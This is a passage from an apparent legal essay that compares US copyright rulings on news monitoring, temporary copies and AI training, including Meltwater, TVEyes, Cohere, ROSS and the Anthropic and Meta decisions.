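The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in New York, gave a narrower reading in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008). Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on its servers instead of in a box at home. The system passed every channel through two buffers, one holding up to 1.2 seconds of programming and the other up to 0.1 seconds, whether or not any customer wanted to record it. Film and television companies sued, and Cablevision waived a fair use defence, so it had to show that it wasn't making copies.

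The court read the definition as requiring both that the work be in a medium from which it can be reproduced and that it stay there for more than a transitory period. Every second of every programme went through the buffers, so the first requirement was met. But new data overwrote each bit within 1.2 seconds, which the court held was too short to meet the second. It thought the Copyright Office's view gave the words "transitory duration" no effect. In MAI, the parties had apparently not argued about duration, and the software had presumably stayed in memory for at least several minutes.

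That leaves a large gap between 1.2 seconds and several minutes. The court called the inquiry "necessarily fact-specific", so neither ruling gives AI developers a fixed time limit. A batch of training text that software replaces within a second or so has a decent argument for falling below the threshold, but an article that stays in a chatbot's input during a ten-minute conversation probably doesn't. A stored dataset or search index lasts as long as its operator keeps it, so the operator can't rely on the threshold.

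### The search engine argument

The threshold could not help Meltwater because its excerpts stayed in clients' inboxes. AP sued the company in February 2012 over 33 articles. Judge Denise Cote decided the copyright claim without a trial because the parties agreed on most of the facts.

Meltwater mainly argued that it was a search engine. It said that its results pointed clients to information and showed where, when and how often a word appeared online, which was a different purpose from reporting the news. Cote assumed that search engines make transformative use of the pages they index, but found that Meltwater wasn't functioning as one. Meltwater sold an expensive subscription, its searches covered a defined list of sites, and it advertised "News at a glance". One employee recommended telling customers that the excerpts saved them from reading the full article.

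The evidence on clicks supported the same conclusion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, clients clicked through to the original articles about 0.08% of the time. Meltwater found no clicks for 26 of the 33 articles. The other seven received 21 clicks in total, 12 of them on a story about Medicare and Medicaid fraud.

Newspaper publishers supporting AP cited a 2010 report that put Google News's click-through rate at 56%, but I doubt that this figure measures the same thing as Meltwater's. Meltwater's is the share of delivered links that clients clicked, and it is hard to believe that people open more than half of the headlines Google shows them. The 56% is more likely to be the share of visits that led to a click, or of visitors who clicked at least once. Cote acknowledged that a rate per report might have been more informative than a rate per article.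 But Meltwater had refused AP's repeated requests for wider data, so she gave no weight to its claim that American clients had clicked through millions of times in six months.

Meltwater also relied on two Ninth Circuit rulings about search engines that displayed low-resolution thumbnails of photographs. The court accepted the fair use defence in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003). In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), which concerned Google's image search, it held that Google was likely to succeed with the defence at trial. Since the thumbnails reproduced whole pictures, Meltwater argued that the amount a search engine copies doesn't matter.

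Cote gave several reasons why this didn't follow. Nobody in those cases disputed that the defendants ran search engines. It is easier to show part of a news story than part of a photograph. The thumbnails were also too small and blurred to replace the originals, but the opening of a news story often gives readers the information they want. Above all, she held that even a real search engine has to prove that its particular display of other people's work is fair.

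Cote also distinguished the excerpts from Meltwater's analytics, such as charts of how much coverage a subject received, in which countries and in what tone. AP had not challenged the analytics, and she treated them as a separate service that could not make the excerpts transformative. The case therefore does not support the idea that a company needs a licence to publish statistics about the news, although the court did not rule on the copies a company makes to calculate them.

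### The rest of the fair use analysis

The purpose of the use therefore favoured AP. The nature of the work slightly favoured Meltwater, because news stories are largely factual and AP had already published them.

Meltwater's excerpts ranged from 4.5% to 61% of an article. American courts set no fixed limit on how much can be copied under fair use, and the Second Circuit has found 8% too much in one case and acceptable in another. Cote paid more attention to which part Meltwater took. It always copied the opening sentence, or lede, which AP's standards editor said was meant to convey "the heart of the story". Meltwater replied that two of the ledes were only teasers, including one about children who would find a note from Santa instead of their videogames. Cote thought the teasers showed how much creativity went into the ledes.

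Meltwater also couldn't show that it needed so much text. Google's news alerts were on average about half as long as Meltwater's excerpts and did not always include the lede. Meltwater's own foreign services weakened its argument that a monitoring tool had to work this way, since it supplied only headlines in Canada and far shorter excerpts in Britain than in the US.

The effect on the market also counted strongly against Meltwater. AP had about 8,000 licensees, who paid it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Three were news clipping services that competed with Meltwater, and one of these had a licence to supply the headline and first 140 characters of a story. Meltwater took up to 300 characters from the opening and paid nothing. It had also won a "mega-contract" from an AP licensee, and in 2010 both AP and Meltwater bid to supply news to the House of Representatives.

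Treating unpaid fees as proof of harm risks circular reasoning, because a company that makes fair use of a work owes no fee. The Second Circuit therefore counts lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". AP met that test easily, since Meltwater's competitors were already paying for the same kind of use.

After rejecting fair use, Cote also rejected four other defences. The most relevant to web crawling was that AP had given Meltwater an implied licence by not requiring the newspapers that carried its stories to use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. She objected that this would make owners responsible for preventing copying. The file also can't specify what a crawler may do with the text, and AP would have needed its licensees to update their files every time it signed up a new customer. Meltwater also reserved the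 right to ignore the file. In her view, a crawler that makes fair use of a page doesn't need an implied licence, and the lack of a robots.txt file doesn't give one to a crawler whose use is unfair. The EU's general mining exception, by contrast, leaves it to owners to opt out.

### The copies that Cote did not rule on

Cote described the crawling of 162,000 sites and the index in detail, but did not analyse the fetch copies or stored copies separately. Her fair use analysis covered the excerpts in clients' reports. She condemned a business model based on "the systematic copying of protected expression" and the sale of the results, but did not say whether the copying would have been lawful if Meltwater had sold only links or charts.

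AP had asked the court to order Meltwater to delete all AP material from its databases and computers. Cote asked for further argument on that request, and noted that AP's delay in suing could at most defeat this part of its claim.

Cote also left open whether Meltwater's clients had infringed. AP alleged that Meltwater, through its archive and newsletter tools, helped them copy and redistribute whole articles. The only evidence of anyone storing a full article came from AP's own investigator, who had used a trial subscription. Clients had, however, put excerpts from two of the articles in ten newsletters. Cote allowed AP to gather more evidence.

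Cote never ruled on either issue. KSL's *AP, Meltwater settle copyright dispute* reports that Meltwater had vowed to appeal, but the companies settled on undisclosed financial terms. Steptoe's *Associated Press and Meltwater Settle Copyright Case* adds that they agreed to develop products together. In July 2013 Cote approved the dismissal of the remaining claims, with each side paying its own costs, according to Justia's *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc. et al*.

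In *AP Wins Key Copyright Action*, AP's lawyers, McNamara, Steinman and colleagues (2013), wrote that the decision "seriously undermines" the idea that companies can scrape, compile and resell free web content as fair use. They are right about reselling, but it is less clear that the decision settles much about scraping alone. It also doesn't bind other judges, because it is a trial court's ruling that nobody appealed.

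### Fox News v TVEyes

Five years later, the Second Circuit considered a media monitoring service when Fox News sued TVEyes over 19 broadcasts. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and used the closed captions to make a searchable transcript. For about $500 a month, clients could search for a word and watch clips of up to ten minutes, starting 14 seconds before someone said it. TVEyes deleted recordings after 32 days unless a client archived them.

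Both sides relied on the court's 2015 ruling that Google Books was fair use. Google had scanned millions of books without permission so that users could search them. For each search term, it showed users at most three "snippets" of three lines from a book, and about 22% of each book's text never appeared. Google showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines might be all that a reader wanted.

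Judge Jacobs (2018), in *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc*, treated the search function and the clips separately. He thought the clips were "at least somewhat transformative", since they let clients find and view relevant material without watching a month of television. But clients used them to learn the news, just as Fox's viewers did. Most news segments are short, so a ten-minute clip would usually contain everything Fox had broadcast on the subject. TVEyes's success showed that people would pay for this kind of access, and TVEyes was depriving Fox of that income. According to Fox, TVEyes had asked it for a licence and been refused. Jacobs held that a failed negotiation didn't entitle TVEyes to copy.

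This is a looser test of market harm than AP had to meet. AP could name competitors of Meltwater that were paying for licences, whereas Fox needed only a "plausibly exploitable market". Judge Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted that the clips were transformative. He argued that the search function found the relevant material and the clips merely delivered it, and that in a case about relaying radio broadcasts over the telephone, the court had already refused to treat greater convenience as transformative.

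Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, so the court expressed no view on it and left TVEyes free to offer it. But Jacobs said that the recordings infringed "at least to the extent" that TVEyes made them to supply clips. This suggests that the same stored copy might be lawful in a search index but unlawful if the company uses it to supply a substitute for the original, though the court didn't have to decide that.

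The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2018. The companies then settled, and a January 2019 court order permanently barred TVEyes from distributing Fox's clips, according to Proskauer's *Fair Use in Flux* (2019). Proskauer thought the Second Circuit had given more weight to market harm than other recent rulings had. The Second Circuit soon relied on *TVEyes* when it rejected fair use for an online marketplace in second-hand digital music.

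### Chatbots that retrieve the news

*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is the closest successor to the Meltwater case. Cohere is a Canadian company that licenses AI models to businesses. Fourteen publishers, including the Guardian, Forbes and the Atlantic, sued it in New York in February 2025. According to News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, they allege that Cohere infringed thousands of articles by training on their content and using it in real time.

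Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim over "substitutive summaries", which readers might use in place of the articles. It argued that its model, Command, put facts into new sentences and copied little or no protected wording. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025. She relied on an exhibit of 75 outputs, 50 of which allegedly reproduced articles verbatim (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025). She found that the publishers had adequately alleged that the outputs were "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles (Tobitt, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*, 2025).

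The court decided only whether the publishers had a plausible claim, not whether Cohere's copying was fair use. The publishers might still lose on individual summaries that take only facts. But in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the Second Circuit rejected fair use for a company that sold abstracts of news articles. On average, the abstracts took two-thirds of the protectable material and kept the same structure. The court found no infringement where the company had copied one paragraph out of six, but called that a "close call". So rewording alone may not avoid infringement if a summary follows the original point by point.

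The case was still in progress in late 2026. In June a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their own newsrooms (Weld, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*, 2026). McMahon's revised schedule, issued in the spring, gives the parties until 18 December 2026 to ask for judgment without a trial (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*, 2026). A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before 2027.

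Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, and the reference publishers Britannica and Merriam-Webster have sued Perplexity, an AI search company. Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* reports that the claims against Cohere and Perplexity are the same. One claim is that scraping articles into a retrieval database is itself infringement, so these cases could decide what AP and Fox left unresolved about stored copies. How far the Perplexity cases had got by late 2026 is less clear. Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) reports that the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

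Tech Policy Press argues that these tools change how people search and let them compare sources and ask further questions, so courts should not see them as machines for abridging articles. This argument is better than Meltwater's because Meltwater's reports added no text of their own. But someone who only wants to know what happened may still read the answer without clicking through to the article, and the publishers will presumably ask for the kind of click-through data that Meltwater refused to provide.

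An operator could also argue that its users make the copies. This worked for Cablevision, because the customer chose which programme to record and the system recorded it automatically. It failed for TVEyes, which itself decided what to record and kept the recordings for 32 days. A chatbot that fetches a page because the user pasted in its address looks more like Cablevision. If the user only asks a question and the system picks the articles, the operator is closer to TVEyes. An operator that wins this argument might still face claims that it induced or contributed to infringement by others. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) notes that McMahon also allowed such claims against Cohere.

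### Where American and British law differ

US law differs most clearly from EU and UK law on very short copies. Under *Cartoon Network*, the one-second buffer that plays a pirated film probably isn't a copy in the US, so the film's source doesn't matter. In the EU and the UK the buffer is a copy, and after *Filmspeler* the temporary-copy exception doesn't protect someone who knowingly plays such a stream.

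The result can be reversed for copies that last a few minutes. Infopaq's text files could be exempt if the system deleted them automatically once it had finished with them, and the court didn't consider how much the newspapers might have earned from licensing them. In the US, a file that lasted several minutes would probably count as a copy, and Infopaq would have had to defend it as fair use, with lost licence fees weighing against it.

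The temporary-copy exception can never cover a permanent archive, however useful the archive is. Fair use can cover one, as Google's database of books shows, but only after a court has weighed the facts. A British company whose process makes only temporary copies can check in advance whether it meets the exception's list of conditions. An American company has more room to argue for its copying but less certainty about the result.

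AP sued Meltwater itself, whereas the British courts ruled on whether its clients needed a licence. In March 2013 Cote noted that Meltwater had lost its argument in Britain that they did not. Four weeks later the UK Supreme Court accepted that argument for clients who only read the reports on Meltwater's website.

No American court ruled on whether Meltwater's readers infringed copyright. The reasoning in MAI suggests that a reader's computer makes a copy if a report stays on the screen for ten minutes. The US statute has no equivalent of the EU's browsing rule, so the reader would have to rely on fair use or on permission implied by the publisher. Publishers have little reason to sue individual readers when they can sue the service.

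## Thomson Reuters v ROSS on copying for internal training

On 29 September 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copying by ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, wasn't fair use, even though its users never saw the copied text. Meltwater and TVEyes had lost over text and clips that their clients could see. The Third Circuit was the first American appeals court to rule on whether a company may train AI on copyrighted text without permission. Its decisions bind federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not in New York or California, where copyright owners have brought most of the big cases against chatbot developers.

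### How ROSS trained its search engine

ROSS's users typed a legal question in ordinary English, and the software returned passages from a database of about ten million public-domain judicial opinions. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) noted that the software was not generative AI. It could only return text that judges had already written.

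Thomson Reuters runs a competing service, Westlaw. Its editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote appears above the opinion, links to the passage it describes and should be no longer than 800 characters where possible. The editors generally follow the court's language, but a headnote also has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

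To train its software, ROSS needed examples of legal questions paired with good and bad answers. Thomson Reuters refused to give it a licence because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo contained one question and four to six passages from opinions. The drafters labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant.

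The drafters based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. For example, a headnote stating that a landlord must explain in writing why he is keeping a deposit might become the question "Must a landlord explain in writing why he is keeping a deposit?" The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its software on them to recognise which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question.

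The memos were stored copies, and training presumably made working copies of them too. Users saw only the judges' words, so the output contained no infringing copies. The case therefore concerns the kinds of copies that Judge Cote did not analyse separately in Meltwater.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the following year. On appeal, ROSS accepted that the contractors had copied headnotes and that it was responsible for what they did. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them, which were the headnotes in dispute.

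### Intermediate copying

ROSS relied on cases about "intermediate copying", in which a company copies a work while developing a product that doesn't contain it. This is the nearest American counterpart to the temporary-copy exception, but whether the copying is allowed depends on why the company needed the copy and hardly at all on how long it lasted.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers copied the code from Sega's cartridges, converted it into a form people could read, printed it out and studied it to learn how a game communicates with the console. The Ninth Circuit held that a copy can infringe at any stage of a product's development, rejecting Accolade's argument that only its finished games mattered. It still found fair use, because copying the code was the only way to get at its functional parts, which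 copyright does not protect, and Accolade had a legitimate reason for wanting them.

The same court went a little further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold software that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Its engineers repeatedly copied the console's built-in software while working out how it behaved, but the final product contained none of Sony's code. The court found fair use even though Connectix's product competed directly with the console.

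*Google v. Oracle* (2021) is a less direct precedent for internal copying because the copied material was in the finished product. Google copied about 11,500 lines of the Java programming platform into its Android phone software so that programmers could keep using commands they already knew. AI developers cite the case mainly because the Supreme Court excused commercial copying that helped people build something new.

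Accolade's printouts would have failed the EU's temporary-copy exception because, like Infopaq's cover sheets, they were not destroyed automatically, though EU law has a separate exception for decompiling software to make programs work together. An American company that relies on *Sega* has to show that it could not reasonably have done without the copy, whereas the temporary-copy exception never required Infopaq to show that its scans were better than reading the papers by hand.

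### Two rulings by one trial judge

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, first considered the argument in 2023. He thought the copying was transformative if the software had only analysed the language of the headnotes to learn how to find quotations from opinions, but that *Sega* and *Connectix* did not help ROSS if it had used the headnotes to make the software reproduce the editors' creative drafting. He left the question to a jury.

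Shortly before the trial, due in August 2024, Bibas reviewed the material again and decided that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough", as he wrote in the District of Delaware's 2025 opinion. He postponed the trial and asked for new arguments. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters.

This time he held that the software cases did not necessarily apply to written prose, and that ROSS's copying was not reasonably necessary anyway, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says he also relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation. Under that ruling, the first fair use factor will often weigh against a commercial use that has much the same purpose as the original, unless the user has another strong justification for copying.

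The judge found market harm because ROSS meant its product to replace Westlaw and because it also harmed a possible market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes the judge's view that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools on the headnotes. Thomson Reuters had used them to train an AI search function called WestSearch Plus. Sag thought the opinion barely engaged with the relevant cases, but conceded that the finding on market harm might not be entirely unreasonable, since ROSS had set out to compete.

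The point about training data matters far more to other developers than the point about competition. Almost any owner can say that it would sell its text for training, so on this reasoning almost any developer that trains without paying causes harm. AP avoided this circularity by naming competitors of Meltwater that already paid.

ROSS appealed before the rest of the case went to trial. According to IPWatchdog's *ROSS Intelligence Appeals Originality, Fair Use Rulings* (2025), it complained that neither of Bibas's opinions had answered the central question under the first fair use factor. ROSS framed that question as whether fair use protects the "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine with "only non-infringing outputs" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*).

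### The appeal court's four factors

The Third Circuit first held that the 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright protection, because an editor had to choose which points of law mattered and how to express them. Bibas had thought that even a headnote quoting a judge word for word could qualify. The appeal court left that question open because none of the 2,243 was a word-for-word quotation.

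*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's fair use analysis factor by factor. On the purpose of the use, the court accepted that converting headnotes into training material was "arguably" slightly different from showing them to lawyers. But ROSS used them to build a product that, like Westlaw's headnotes, helps people find relevant law, and the court called this use "minimally transformative, at best".

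The result depends largely on how broadly a court describes the purpose of the copying. If the purpose of a headnote is to tell a lawyer what a case decided, then ROSS's purpose was different, because its software used the headnotes only to learn how to rank passages. The court instead looked at the finished product, which had the same purpose as Westlaw. *Connectix* is hard to reconcile with that approach, because Connectix won even though its program had the same purpose as the PlayStation it imitated.

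The cases differ in whether the copying was necessary. Connectix couldn't find out how the console worked without copying Sony's software. ROSS had ten million free opinions from which its contractors could have written their own questions, but the drafters used headnotes because these were "an easy way" to frame the questions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. It also distinguished Google's book search, which could send readers to buy the books, whereas ROSS hoped its users would leave Westlaw.

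The nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS, as it had favoured Meltwater, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.

On the amount taken, ROSS said that it had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400, so the figure presumably covers all the headnotes ROSS had used. The 2,243 are nearer 0.008%. Neither percentage would have helped ROSS, because the court treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed.

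On the amount copied, the appeal court was harsher than Bibas, who had counted this factor in ROSS's favour because the public never saw the headnotes. The Second Circuit's Google Books ruling had also looked mainly at how much text became available to the public. A developer whose outputs don't reproduce the copied text would prefer that test, though Google was also helped by its use being transformative.

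The market harm factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also argued that there was a market for licensing training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026). But losing customers to a substitute is enough to decide this factor even if no such market exists, so the ruling gives weak support to copyright owners who don't compete with the developer they are suing.

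The court said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters, counted against ROSS. It recounted that the company had tried to get into Westlaw with the login details of a law firm that had invested in ROSS, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee had posed as a lawyer in solo practice when asking about an account.

### Building codes that anyone can read

ROSS's lawyer opened his argument in June 2026 by telling the judges that their decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, issued on 7 April, required them to reverse, according to the transcript (Third Circuit, 2026). Judge Restrepo, who wrote that decision, was presiding.

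ASTM is a non-profit organisation that writes technical standards and earns much of its income from them. UpCodes, a for-profit company with an online library of building codes, published the full text of several ASTM standards for anyone to read for free and sold subscriptions with extra features (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, 2026). The standards were part of the International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places had adopted as law. The Third Circuit agreed with the trial judge that UpCodes was likely to succeed with a fair use defence, and it pointed to a similar 2023 ruling against ASTM by the federal appeals court in Washington (Law360, *3rd Circuit*, 2026).

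Within six months, the same court sided with UpCodes, which put whole works on the internet, and against ROSS, which showed its users nothing it had copied. Keeping the copies internal evidently didn't decide the matter. A builder in Philadelphia has to comply with the standards UpCodes posted and can't know what the law requires without reading them, whereas a lawyer can read an opinion without Westlaw's headnotes, which bind no court. The ruling for UpCodes was also only preliminary, a prediction that its defence would probably succeed, while ROSS lost on undisputed evidence.

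The lawyer's comparison was better on another point, because both companies said they were widening access to the law and both made money from it. ROSS also told the court that a ruling against it would hold back AI development, but neither argument changed the result.

### Generative AI and the next appeal

Authors Alliance, which generally favours broad fair use, backed ROSS on appeal. Its brief warned that Bibas's reasoning could inhibit artists who sketch famous paintings to study them and researchers who copy material to extract facts (IPWatchdog, *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment*, 2025). After the ruling, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for getting "merger" wrong and doing fair use a disservice.

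Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. This is a serious objection to protecting headnotes, because an editor who has to state a holding accurately, briefly and in roughly the judge's own terms has few options. But the 2,243 headnotes were the ones that differed most clearly from the opinions, which suggests that the editors had found another way to put the point. The objection is also specific to this kind of text, and would be little help to a developer that trained on novels or newspaper features.

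The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, drew a broader lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The court took care to say that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected other courts to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

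Both readings have some merit. The court's method doesn't depend on what kind of model a company trains, and a developer that uses news archives to build a news-answering service would have trouble explaining how it differs from ROSS. A general chatbot is harder to compare with ROSS. It writes new text and serves thousands of purposes that a given article never had, and its developer can argue that no free collection could replace modern writing the way ten million public opinions could have replaced the headnotes. Copyright owners would answer that the developer could have bought licences. Two California judges had already found fair use for chatbot developers in June 2025, and the Third Circuit's ruling doesn't bind them.

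ROSS asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had "asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*), and ROSS's lawyers said they would go to the Supreme Court. They have 90 days, until early March 2027, unless they obtain an extension. The Supreme Court accepts few cases and prefers those on which appeals courts disagree, and most of the other AI copyright suits are still before trial judges.

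## The Anthropic and Meta rulings on training chatbots

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Meta, which makes the Llama models, both downloaded books in bulk from pirate sites and trained language models on them. Groups of authors sued each company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) on 23 June 2025, and Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) two days later. Both judges found that the training in front of them was fair use, but Chhabria thought most training of this kind would turn out to be illegal, and he criticised Alsup for ignoring the reason.

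### Three sets of books at Anthropic

Anthropic set out to collect "all the books in the world". In early 2021 its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. Anthropic downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) that June, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022.

The company later became nervous about this and in 2024 hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company stored the scans and the pirated files in one central library.

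For each new model, engineers chose some of the books, copied them into a training set, removed page numbers and other clutter, and converted the text into tokens. These copies were all stored, and training repeatedly made working copies from them. The authors said the finished weights also contained compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed for the purposes of his ruling that they did.

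Alsup held that the training copies were fair use. The books were there to be read, whereas Anthropic used them to build a model that writes new text, a use he called "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user any of their text, and Anthropic ran filters to prevent that. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. His assumption about the weights did not change the result, because any copies inside the model served the same purpose as the rest of the training. This reasoning helps only developers whose products keep memorised text from users.

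The authors also argued that Anthropic could have trained on other books or paid people to write good examples. Alsup accepted this but held that copying only has to be reasonably necessary. A model needs billions of words, so choosing any one book was about as reasonable as choosing another. The Third Circuit was much less forgiving of ROSS, which could have used free court opinions instead.

Scanning the books was fair use on narrower grounds unrelated to AI, because Anthropic had bought each paper copy, the scan replaced it, and nobody outside the company received the scan. Alsup compared this to putting journals on microfilm to save space. The authors might have preferred to sell Anthropic digital editions at a higher price, but he did not think copyright entitled them to that.

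The pirated library was not fair use, and Alsup counted all four factors against it.

### Why the library counted against Anthropic

Anthropic argued that the library was only a step towards training, so the training should excuse it. Alsup noted that the company kept books after deciding never to train on them, that hundreds of engineers had access to the files, and that staff described the collection as a general resource for research. He concluded that building a library was a separate, ordinary use, because people normally pay for the books in their libraries. Each pirated copy took the place of one that Anthropic could have bought.

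Anthropic could keep its scans indefinitely because it had bought the original books. It had no such justification for keeping the pirated files, and training could not excuse keeping them for other purposes.

Anthropic had withdrawn a spreadsheet that showed which data went into which models, and Alsup also held the gaps in the evidence against the company. A developer in the same position would presumably want records showing why it made each stored copy and when it deleted that copy.

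Anthropic cited *Sega* and *Connectix*, the software cases on intermediate copying, but Alsup pointed out that the engineers in those cases had started from copies they had bought. He also doubted that a company could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site that it could have bought, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. He said he did not need to decide the case on that basis, so this is a strong hint rather than a holding.

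### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies. American law lets copyright owners claim damages set by statute without proving a loss, normally from $750 a work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class action eventually covered 482,460 works, so the possible damages ranged from about $360 million to more than $72 billion. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work.

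Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) shows why the list has far fewer entries than the seven million files. The list covers only books that had a standard commercial identifier and whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office within set time limits. Many of the files were presumably duplicates too.

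The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, including for training. They kept any claims about what Claude has produced, and about anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic therefore did not buy a licence to train on these books in future. The $3,000 is what it paid to avoid a trial over piracy, not a market price for such a licence, since Alsup had already held that training did not require one.

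The judge also cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. By early September, two sets of law firms had appealed over fees, and a class member had filed an appeal that also objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). About 100 authors and publishers who had opted out were bringing their own lawsuits. Those lawsuits could eventually allow an appeals court to review Alsup's view of training, a review the settlement otherwise prevents.

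### How Meta won

Meta at first planned to pay for books and discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but it found that authors usually held the rights it needed and that no organisation could license them collectively. Only one publisher quoted a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to see whether the books were useful, and the following spring, after staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, it decided to train on them. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several pirate libraries. The downloads included at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued, among them Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz.

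Chhabria held that a court has to consider a download in light of its purpose, and that Meta's purpose was training, so he did not treat the downloads as a separate wrong. He gave the example of downloading pirated books to write an article about pirate libraries, which would almost certainly be fair use. The source might have mattered if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising income, but the authors had no evidence of that.

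The difference from Bartz is partly factual, because there was no evidence that Meta kept a general library. But the two judges would probably disagree about a developer that downloads a pirated book, trains on it and deletes it. Chhabria treated the download as fair if the training is fair, whereas Alsup doubted that such a download could ever be fair.

The authors' claim then depended on market harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but Meta had trained its models not to, and even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 tokens from any book. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because lost fees for transformative uses do not count as market harm. Alsup had also rejected the argument, which Judge Bibas had accepted in ROSS four months earlier.

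Meta also produced expert evidence that releasing Llama 3 had no visible effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors offered no evidence to rebut it, so Meta won.

Chhabria stressed the limits of his ruling. It binds only the thirteen authors, and he wrote that it shows only that they "made the wrong arguments" and failed to back up the right one. He also considered whether companies break the law by training on protected works without permission, and said that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". He left open a claim that Meta had distributed books to other people by using file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a file while downloading it.

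### Market dilution

Chhabria thought the right argument was market dilution. A model trained on copyrighted books can help people produce huge numbers of new books quickly and cheaply. If readers buy these instead of the originals, or can't find the originals among them, authors earn less and have less reason to write, even if the new books copy nothing. He thought this would hurt some works much more than others. For example, a new crime writer might never get noticed, while Agatha Christie would keep her readers.

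Alsup had dismissed much the same complaint, comparing it to an objection that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to more competing books. He wrote that copyright exists to encourage original works and does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

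Alsup's position has a lot of legal logic behind it, because copyright does not cover ideas, genres or styles. Anyone may read fifty romance novels and write another. If each competing book is lawful, it seems odd to hold the developer responsible for all of them together. Meta and a group of law professors argued on this basis that a model's outputs can count as market harm only if they themselves infringe copyright.

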